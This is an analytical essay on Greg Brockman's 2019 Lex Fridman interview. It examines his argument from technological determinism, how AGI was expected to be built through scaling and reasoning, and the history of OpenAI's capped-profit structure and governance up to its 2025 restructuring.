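# Greg Brockman's 2019 interview with Lex Fridman on OpenAI and AGI

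## The interview and Brockman's starting argument

On 3 April 2019 Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released an interview with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the research organisation OpenAI and its chief technology officer at the time. The episode, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Greg Brockman* (2019), runs for an hour and 25 minutes and is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. They discuss how OpenAI expected to build AGI, who would own the gains and how to keep it safe.

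Brockman came to AI from software. He grew up in North Dakota, dropped out of Harvard and MIT, joined the payments company Stripe in 2010 and became its chief technology officer. He left in 2015 to help found OpenAI. He described this background in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in the newsletter Stratechery in September 2026, which also covers several of the questions Fridman asked him.

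*Lexicap*, Karpathy's collection of transcripts of Fridman's podcast, includes the 2019 interview. Karpathy made the transcripts with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and this one has obvious mishearings, so quoting from it takes some care. It gives "determinism" as "digitalism", Isaac Asimov as "Asa Geismov", and at one point Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as "Eli". Readers can check doubtful words against the transcript on Metacast, a podcast app.

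### OpenAI in April 2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) reported that by March 2019 it had around 100 people working in three areas. Capabilities staff worked to extend what AI systems could do, safety staff worked on aligning those systems with human values, and policy staff worked on how society should govern them. Brockman summed up the policy question as "whose values?"

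Fridman asked about two recent decisions. Fearing misuse, OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text). It had also just created OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control.

Brockman justified much of this by pointing to the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that he said took about a year to compile. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered its publication that April. In the charter, OpenAI promises to spread the benefits of AGI widely, do the research needed to make it safe, remain a technical leader in the field and cooperate with other institutions. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a higher bar than matching a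 person, though it excludes anything that nobody pays for. With Fridman, Brockman spoke more loosely of something as capable as a human and much more scalable. In 2026 he told Stratechery that he had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that the term had turned out to be blurry. He added that "we're into the AGI era now".

### The argument

Early on, Fridman asked whether civilisation as a whole is a kind of intelligent system. Brockman liked the idea. He described the economy as a superhuman machine that optimises something, and companies as things that act in ways none of their employees quite chose. He mentioned psychohistory, the invented science in Asimov's *Foundation* novels that predicts what enormous populations will do almost regardless of what individuals want. This led him to technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course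 which individuals can do little to change. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Inventors all build on the same earlier work, so nobody can hope to create something that no one else ever would. Two people invented the telephone on the same day.
2. An individual can move the date a little. Without Einstein, relativity might have taken another 20 years.
3. The one thing an inventor can really choose is the "initial conditions" of a technology's birth, and these shape the decades that follow.
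4. General intelligence will arrive at some point, so people who worry about how it turns out should help to build it.

Brockman didn't state this conclusion to Fridman in exactly those words, but OpenAI had already put a version of it in its Charter, which says that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar argument in a 2015 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Unlike Brockman's version of the argument, Altman's included a rival.

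### What the history of invention supports

The telephone is a good example, though its history is a little less tidy than Brockman made it sound. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray worked separately on the problem and filed papers at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Special relativity also fits, since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics by 1905. General relativity fits his argument less well because the closest rival, David Hilbert, was working from Einstein's own ideas.

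Cases like these show that people who share the same tools and are looking for the same result often reach it at about the same time. They don't show that a technology will arrive whatever a society decides. The sample is also biased, because duplicated inventions can be counted from patents and priority disputes, but there are no such records of inventions that nobody pursued. Human reproductive cloning may be one of the missing cases. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported doing it. But cloning a person never promised nearly as much money as AGI does.

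Cost also matters. Bell needed a workshop and an assistant, whereas OpenAI expected in March 2019 to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers. When only a handful of organisations can afford an attempt, each one's decision matters more, and whether someone else would have done it depends on the plans of a few boards and governments.

Brockman's other example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He marvelled that an entire industry had kept to it for 50 years. But chip makers planned their products around that rate, so some of the regularity came from coordination. This supports his point about how little any one firm can do, but it weakens his case for inevitability, because an industry that can coordinate around one pace could in principle coordinate around a slower one.

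The AI industry of 2026, in which several companies sell comparable models, supports Brockman's argument less than it seems to, because those companies did not work independently. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, one of its main competitors, and every laboratory has been able to read OpenAI's papers and see its products. It seems safe to say that somebody would have pursued AGI without OpenAI, but it is much less clear when they would have reached it.

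### Whether timing matters

Brockman treated a shift in the date as a small thing. That may be true for relativity, but the years before a dangerous technology arrives are when people can prepare for it. Brockman had said so himself a few weeks earlier in *The OpenAI Mission*, where he and Sutskever argued that people should deal with AGI's safety and policy risks before anyone creates it, because powerful systems are hard to change once they are in use. OpenAI also worries in its Charter about a race late in AGI's development "without time for adequate safety precautions". If precautions take time, 20 extra years would help enormously, and even two might determine whether people are ready.

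His later views are consistent with this. In 2026 he told Stratechery about what OpenAI calls the "Defender's Window", a period in which defenders of computer systems have strong AI before attackers do. He wanted every company to treat it as an urgent priority, and said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on its own security. He was talking about who gets a capability first, not when it first exists, but his advice makes sense only if fairly short intervals matter a lot.

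### The internet as a model

Brockman cited the internet as an example of how founding choices last. He said other groups were trying to build similar networks, and the one that won came from people with an open, academic mindset who wanted anyone to be able to connect. He thought the next 40 years largely followed that approach. Fridman gave Wikipedia's decision not to carry advertising as a second example, and Brockman agreed that OpenAI was trying to set similar conditions for AGI.

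Right after his remark about the 40 years, and before Fridman mentioned Wikipedia, Brockman briefly conceded that the internet was perhaps "starting to shift in a different direction". If good initial conditions wear off, choosing them well is not enough, and someone also has to defend them against people who would gain from changing them. Conditions that last 40 years may not last long enough for a technology that Brockman called the most transformative humans will ever create.

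OpenAI's own founding conditions lasted a much shorter time. *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes Brockman's early hope that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and collaborate widely. A little over three years after its founding, OpenAI had investors and had started to withhold research. Brockman could fairly reply that conditions matter on the day AGI arrives rather than when a laboratory opens. But the outcome would then depend on who is in control at that time, which a founder cannot settle in advance.

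Brockman and Sutskever also used the internet to show how hard it is to repair a system after release, citing the difficulty of adding security to it. The openness and weak security of the network's early design both lasted, so founders pass on a system's flaws along with the features they are proud of.

It is also possible that the internet won because it was open, since an open network is easier to join and so grows faster. In that case it won through competition, which its founders' values happened to suit. The lesson for AGI would be rather bleak, because nobody has shown that competition between laboratories favours the careful one, and Brockman feared that it would put that laboratory at a disadvantage.

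### Joining the race

Even if AGI is coming and founding conditions do last, a new laboratory can make things worse by speeding up the race. It adds to the total effort by hiring researchers and buying computers, its results show rivals what works, and its presence gives them another competitor they could lose to. Brockman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that competitive races always bring huge pressure to get rid of safety. He gave the example of self-driving cars, where each team sees that the slower path is safer but takes the fast one because it expects to lose otherwise.

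His determinism makes the problem worse because it gives a founder who accepts it a reason to hurry. If others will soon build whatever OpenAI builds, only a project at or near the front can set the initial conditions.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's arrival prompted a response from its rivals. Transformer recounts an email in which Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. That is second-hand, and competing for staff does not necessarily speed up research. Brockman's later boast to Stratechery that OpenAI has "been consistently the pioneer" in moving the field forward is more telling. A pioneer may bring the date forward by only a few months, but it is hard to maintain both that OpenAI has led the field for years and that its existence barely affected the timetable.

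The best defence of OpenAI's decision to join the race is that if Google and others were going to build AGI anyway, staying out would have left one fewer safety-minded team in it. As a remedy for racing, Brockman also offered a promise to help a like-minded project that pulled ahead, though he admitted that the promise could not work if only OpenAI made it. The two sides disagree about how much sooner AGI will come because OpenAI exists and how much safer it will be, neither of which anybody has measured.

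Brockman asked, before Fridman could, how OpenAI could talk about the risks of AGI and still try to build it. Fridman then asked how hard it would be to keep AI development on a positive track. Brockman answered by describing OpenAI's three arms, of which one builds AI systems, one develops technical ways to make them follow human values, and one works on governance. He thought many people look at the technical problem, decide that nobody could ever write down what humans want, and stop there. OpenAI's early experiments suggested to him that a system could learn this from data.

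This shows that OpenAI was working on the risks it might create, but not that the total risk goes down when OpenAI builds AI. For that, Brockman needs the Charter's premise that influence belongs to those at the cutting edge. The premise has some merit, since researchers can test safety methods properly only on systems that exist. But later in the interview he said that the national highway regulator should oversee self-driving cars, and that regulator doesn't build cars. Working at the frontier is one way to have influence, but the argument from determinism can't show whether it was the best one available in 2015.

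### The benefits he expected

Brockman thought people gave too little attention to AGI's possible benefits. A system as capable as a person, and far easier to copy, could read the whole scientific literature and look for cures for every disease. It could develop technology for material abundance and help clean up the environment, perhaps by inventing small biodegradable robots that turn ocean debris into harmless molecules. Brockman and Sutskever had imagined a network of computerised doctors, cheap and open to everyone, with more clinical experience than any human could gain. Brockman would first ask an AGI how to make sure all this goes well, though he would treat its answer as one piece of advice among several.

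The closest thing to those doctors in 2026 is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people ask it health questions each week, though that much use is only weak evidence that anyone gets better.

Brockman gave two reasons why harms come to mind more easily than benefits. First, new technology is hard to picture. To predict Uber in 1950, a person would have had to foresee the internet, satellite positioning and a phone in every pocket. Second, destroying is easier than creating, both to imagine and to do, because one thing going wrong can spoil an outcome that needs many things to go right. He said many people stop thinking once they reach the negative story. He meant this to explain a bias, but if a good future does depend on many things going right, the asymmetry is also a reason to worry.

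In 2026 Brockman is OpenAI's president. He took over the ChatGPT product business in July (PYMNTS, *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure*, 2026). By late August he was running day-to-day operations, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, with Altman still chief executive.

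## How Brockman expected AGI to be built

All of this assumes that somebody can build AGI reasonably soon, which many AI researchers doubted in 2019. Brockman told Lex Fridman that people had been getting excited about AI and then disappointed for 60 or 70 years. After two "winters", when funding and interest collapsed, AGI had become an almost taboo subject. He thought researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from this, and that deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had finally given them a method that could work.

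He gave three reasons. Deep learning is general, because the same few tools work for speech recognition, translation and game playing. It is competent, because a deep network outperforms 40 years of conventional computer vision research. And it scales, because a larger network with more data and computing power works better.

In 2019 most AI systems were not general, even though the method for building them was. Engineers could train a translator and a Go player in much the same way, but the translator couldn't play Go. A general method gives some reason to hope for a general system, though it doesn't guarantee one. Brockman said that scaling up existing systems would not be enough, because the field still lacked some ideas, especially about reasoning.

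### Perceptrons and bigger computers

Brockman got the history broadly right but some dates wrong. He dated the perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, to 1959, along with a New York Times article predicting that it would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in 1957, and the article appeared in July 1958. The article did contain those predictions, and it also reported that the US Navy expected the machine to be conscious of its own existence.

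Brockman said that critics then spent ten years trying to discredit the approach, and succeeded. The timing fits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, but they proved mathematical limits on what a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights can compute. For example, it cannot learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The usual explanation for the revival of neural networks in the 1980s is backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each weight in a multi-layer network contributed to an error. Brockman thought the real cause was larger computers, and that backpropagation came afterwards. He had the order wrong, since Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970 and Paul Werbos discussed applying it to neural networks in the 1970s, well before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it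 famous in 1986. But the delay supports his argument a little. If the algorithm existed for over a decade without starting a revival, something else must have changed, and cheaper computing is a good candidate.

It can't be the whole explanation, though, because a single-layer perceptron fails at exclusive or however fast the computer is. Better computers made multi-layer networks practical to run and backpropagation made them trainable, and neither would have achieved much alone. Brockman also exaggerated in saying that people were running networks of about 20 neurons. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, had about 300 units and 18,000 weights. It was still far smaller than the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest in 2012, the year Brockman gave for deep learning's breakthrough. That network had 60 million parameters,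 the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

### GPT-2 and OpenAI Five

Brockman cited OpenAI's own work as evidence that scaling up still improved models. GPT-2, he said, was just a larger version of GPT, which OpenAI had released in June 2018. GPT had 117 million parameters and the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, about 13 times as many. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 on more than ten times as much text. GPT had set some records and produced a few promising passages, but GPT-2 could write coherent prose. It had also learned some facts about the physical world from text alone. For example, it wrote about smoke coming from flames, although it also wrote about fires burning underwater. Brockman took this ability to learn about the world from text as a sign that general intelligence probably doesn't need a body.

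OpenAI trained GPT on books and GPT-2 on web pages, so the kind of text changed along with the amount, and comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of size. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI provided better evidence. They trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows. The error follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computing power multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or roughly 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. But nobody can tell from this curve which new abilities that reduction will bring. Brockman had already admitted that OpenAI would scale GPT-2 up by 10, 100 and 1,000 times without knowing what it would get. The hundredfold step took little more than a year. OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in May 2020.

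His other example was OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. OpenAI chose Dota because it is messier than chess or Go, and because nobody had managed to program a good player by hand. The system learned through self-play. Two agents that know nothing play each other until one stumbles on something slightly useful, then both learn it and the cycle repeats. Brockman said this took about 100,000 processor cores and hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), and gave the system hundreds of years of experience every day. The learning algorithm was standard, but OpenAI ran it at about a thousand times the scale of its earlier tests. John Schulman, who created the algorithm, had not thought it could plan so far ahead. The system also coped well with human opponents, whose style of play was nothing like what it met in training.

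OpenAI Five had lost both of its games against leading teams in August 2018, and at the time of the interview Brockman was looking forward to a final match against the world champions. On 13 April 2019, ten days after the episode came out, OpenAI Five beat the champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI had limited both sides to 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters.

The victory's implications for AGI are less clear. By OpenAI's count, the system had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota, while a professional with 10,000 hours of practice has played for a little over one year. Brockman compared the agents to insects, which are born with the results of a long evolutionary history, and said they couldn't learn calculus. So OpenAI Five is good evidence that a familiar algorithm can do surprising things at enormous scale, but it also shows how inefficient this kind of learning can be.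 The training depended on a simulator that could supply endless games. Brockman answered the concern about relying on simulation by citing Dactyl, an OpenAI robot hand that learned in simulation, using the Dota training system, and then worked in the physical world.

Fridman asked about *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay the computer scientist Rich Sutton had published a few weeks earlier. Sutton argued that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Brockman agreed that the best ideas keep improving with more computing power, but he wanted "ideas plus scale", not computing power alone. OpenAI's projects typically began with a few people and a small experiment, and got big teams and big computers only after showing some promise. He stressed, however, that some behaviour appears only at large scale. A small experiment can therefore make a good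 idea look worse than it is.

### Why a bigger GPT-2 would not reason

Brockman thought that just making language models larger was unlikely to produce full reasoning. He said GPT-2 had slightly the wrong "type signature", a programmer's term for the kinds of input a function takes and output it returns. A person can spend more or less effort on a problem, and thinking harder often gives a better answer. GPT-2 can't vary its effort this way within a single step. It passes the text through its layers once to produce each token (a word or part of one), and the amount of work is about the same however difficult the problem is.

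Some rough arithmetic helps here. A model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. For the full GPT-2, an answer one token long therefore costs

2 × 1.5 billion = 3 billion operations.

Brockman's suggested repair was to have the model generate a whole sequence of thoughts and keep only the last part. If it writes 1,000 tokens of thought first, it spends another

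1,000 × 3 billion = 3 trillion operations.

The model is no bigger, but it has done about a thousand times as much work, and it can write more for a hard question than for an easy one. (This leaves out the cost of reading the question and of looking back over earlier text.)

The order of the computation matters as well as the amount. Sutskever, who was starting a reasoning team with Brockman in 2019, later described a neural network on the podcast Clearer Thinking as a computer that does a lot of computing in parallel but a limited amount in sequence. The full GPT-2 has 48 layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can take before it has to produce a token. Writing out its thoughts lets a model take more steps, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add the two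 numbers it has written.

Brockman described this as the minimum change needed. He also linked reasoning to the ability to handle situations unlike anything in one's experience. He wasn't sure whether that would take a small tweak or decades of new ideas.

### From written thoughts to reasoning models

Other researchers had already worked on variable computation. In 2016 Alex Graves of DeepMind proposed *Adaptive Computation Time*, which lets a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence item by item) learn how many steps to take on each item. After every step the network produces a halting probability, and it stops when these add up to nearly one. Training penalises extra steps to discourage unnecessary computation. Graves's network did this extra work internally, without writing it out. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues came closer to Brockman's version by training a model to write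 out its working for algebra problems.

GPT-2 was probably too small to benefit much from Brockman's fix. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt. It raised the score of their largest model, with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57% on a set of school maths problems. Small models gained little or nothing, and often wrote fluent but illogical working. The benefit appeared at around 100 billion parameters, so Brockman's fix needed a model of roughly GPT-3's size to be much use.

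In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which was very close to what Brockman had sketched five years earlier. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chains of thought. Users saw the answer and a summary of the thoughts, but not the thoughts themselves. On a math competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. It also did better when it had longer to think.

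On at least one test, larger and better language models had made much less progress over the years. Willison (2024) quoted François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, as saying that scores on the first version of its ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so the comparison somewhat overstates its improvement over the earlier models.

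Keeping only the end of a model's reasoning works well for a single question but seems to work less well for long tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on small games that come without instructions. In one set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other, the software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first set-up and 98.6% in the second. More reasoning helped when Astra had only notes, since it scored 17.5% at the low setting, though oddly it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none". In the second set-up it scored 96.7% even at "none", so some of the improvement probably came from better handling of the history.

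Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier he would have expected AI to need extremely long contexts (the text a model can consider at once), but that writing notes in a scratchpad "just goes unreasonably far".

In 2019 Brockman left open whether reasoning would need radical new ideas or a slight reshaping of existing systems. At least up to o1, a slight reshaping was mostly enough. Models still wrote one token at a time, and OpenAI already knew a lot about reinforcement learning. But it took five years to make models large enough for their thoughts to be useful and to find training that improved them. That was longer than the two years his projects usually took, but far short of the decades he had allowed for. It is harder to say whether Astra needed anything more radical, because Brockman would not discuss its architecture.

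### His tests of reasoning

When Fridman asked what would impress him, Brockman named theorem proving, then added programming and security analysis of code, which he said draw on the same core reasoning. He expected good results to be hard to get in 2019. Sutskever and Stanislas Polu had a language model proving theorems by September 2020, and by late 2026 AI had made impressive progress on all three problems.

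On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

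Fridman had said it would be exciting if the reasoning team proved that P equals NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. That question is still open, but AI has settled a related one. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving it with n variables takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) discusses OpenAI's AI-generated refutation, which came with a machine-checked proof. The refutation doesn't imply that P equals NP, because P allows only polynomial time, and a running time such as 2^√n grows more slowly than every 2^(cn) but faster than every polynomial.

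The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon" in programming, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Work that people rely on needs a higher success rate than half, but in 2019 GPT-2 could barely write a coherent story.

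Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

Brockman didn't mention that a computer can usually check the results of these tests, by seeing whether a proof passes the checker, a program passes its tests or an attack gets in. Because software can grade millions of attempts, these tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well. Success at them is therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than it would have seemed in 2019. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about deep learning, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He calls the model impressive but expects it to do best where people can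 verify the answers, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### Whether AGI has arrived

In 2019 Brockman said AGI would come "certainly within our lifetimes", and possibly much sooner than people expected. The second prediction was bolder than the first, which allowed for several decades because he was 31. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

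Seven years after the interview, at Astra's launch, Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" on AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, continuing his bet on scale. But AGI had not come as the single moment he once expected, and he told Stratechery that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", but thinks it has become a marketing term. Altman has said much the same as Siegler, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

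Much of the dispute is about definitions. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but OpenAI has also described it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the first definition contains a value judgement about which work counts, and that the second doesn't specify which humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what. The Charter's test also looks difficult for Astra to pass, because Astra works through software and a lot of paid work, such as nursing and building, is physical. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

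Some people think the announcement came years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He considers generality separate from ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while those early models were general but not very capable. Two other researchers Musser spoke to think AGI is still to come. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Joscha Bach argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

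Bach's objection is the closest to Brockman's standard in 2019. He called the systems of the time "proto AGI", partly because they couldn't learn as quickly as an AGI would. He thought a real Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation) would include teaching the machine calculus and watching it solve new problems.

ARC Prize has some of the best evidence on this, since it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Four months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the same benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended.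 Astra can learn a small, unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, but nobody has shown that it can learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does over several months.

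## The capped-profit company and who would own AGI's gains

Brockman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI had realised about two years earlier that it would need "many billions of dollars" for the enormous computers AGI might depend on. This was far more than it could raise as a nonprofit. Very few people will give a billion dollars to a nonprofit, because donors get no financial return however well it does. OpenAI also had to hire researchers from companies such as Google, which could pay them partly in shares.

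Brockman was right about the money. OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received about $130 million in donations in total. Microsoft alone invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards, according to The Decoder, which is about 100 times as much. But that doesn't show that OpenAI had to accept any particular terms, and most of the later argument was about the terms it accepted.

### How OpenAI LP worked

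Brockman said OpenAI had looked at every legal structure it could find and that none was quite right, so it invented one. The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled it, and investors and employees were the limited partners, who could share in the returns.

Each limited partner agreed a maximum return in advance. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for the first round and expected lower multiples in later rounds, when investors would be taking less risk. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive at most

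100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

If that investment's share of the returns reached $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If it reached only $800 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The company's first duty was to the Charter, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company. Only board members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members (Brockman, Sutskever and Altman) worked for the company.

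OpenAI also said it would focus on research rather than commercial products, and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. But it said in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

### Guardrails for companies and for AGI

Fridman didn't see why profit should stop a company from doing good. Brockman answered that it is much easier to name for-profit companies with a huge impact than nonprofits. He said a company that funds itself can keep growing, while in nonprofits "just not enough happens". But he added that companies do harm when society sets the wrong guardrails, as with loggers in the rainforest. He thought AGI posed much the same problem, since companies and AGI are both powerful, partly autonomous and better than any single person at many things. He said the benefits of either could be massive with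 good guardrails.

The analogy is good, but it leaves out who sets the rules. Legislatures and courts are independent of a logging company and can punish it. OpenAI wrote most of its own rules, and the people it meant to restrain had a say in changing them.

When Fridman asked why OpenAI wouldn't keep an AGI's power for itself, Brockman's first answer was "the charter". He added that the nonprofit's board had the final say and a duty to the mission. But he thought the most powerful people day to day were the employees, who held "the keys to the technical kingdom". OpenAI tried to hire people who would act for the charter even if it meant some personal sacrifice. Anyone could take him, Altman or Sutskever aside and tell them they were wrong, and he said people did this all the time.

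### Early criticism

TechCrunch reported in March 2019 that many critics thought the profits were "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved much the same. It also noted that OpenAI had promised in 2015 to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan was more sympathetic in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He thought the plan made sense for people who believed AGI might come soon and would need a lot of computing power, and that much of the quarrel was about whether OpenAI itself believed this. But he also described the critics' worry that one restructuring could lead to another, and asked how anyone could know that the cap would not later rise from 100 times to 1,000 times.

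In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap would double in about four years, and a cap of 100 times an investment would pass 1,000 times before 2040. OpenAI has not published the full terms of the caps, so it is hard to say how much they had loosened before OpenAI abolished them.

### The board and the staff in 2023

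On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive and Brockman had returned too. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, including Sutskever, left the board.

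The legal safeguard worked as Brockman had described it, since a board with no duty to investors dismissed the chief executive without consulting them. But the board couldn't make the dismissal last, because the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft and leave the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly anyone in it.

He had hoped that the employees would use that power for the Charter. It is hard to judge whether they did so in 2023. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. But the board had explained very little, and many employees may have believed it was wrecking the mission. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the dispute wasn't simply between safety and profit.

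Speaking up also became riskier than Brockman had suggested. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and become a separate charity. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge, and it completed the conversion on 28 October.

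OpenAI has since removed the caps. According to the company's *Our structure*, every owner now holds ordinary shares, whose value can rise without limit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Altman said caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the caps mattered only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they thought that was possible.

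The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to object. The main ones appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
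- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. A second director of the nonprofit had to give up any seat there within a year.
- The company must publish the Charter and report on its progress towards the mission every year. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

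These are weaker than the 2019 rules, which put the Charter first in everything. The mission now overrides profit only in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, gives lobbying as an example of an area this doesn't cover. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, which left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell it.

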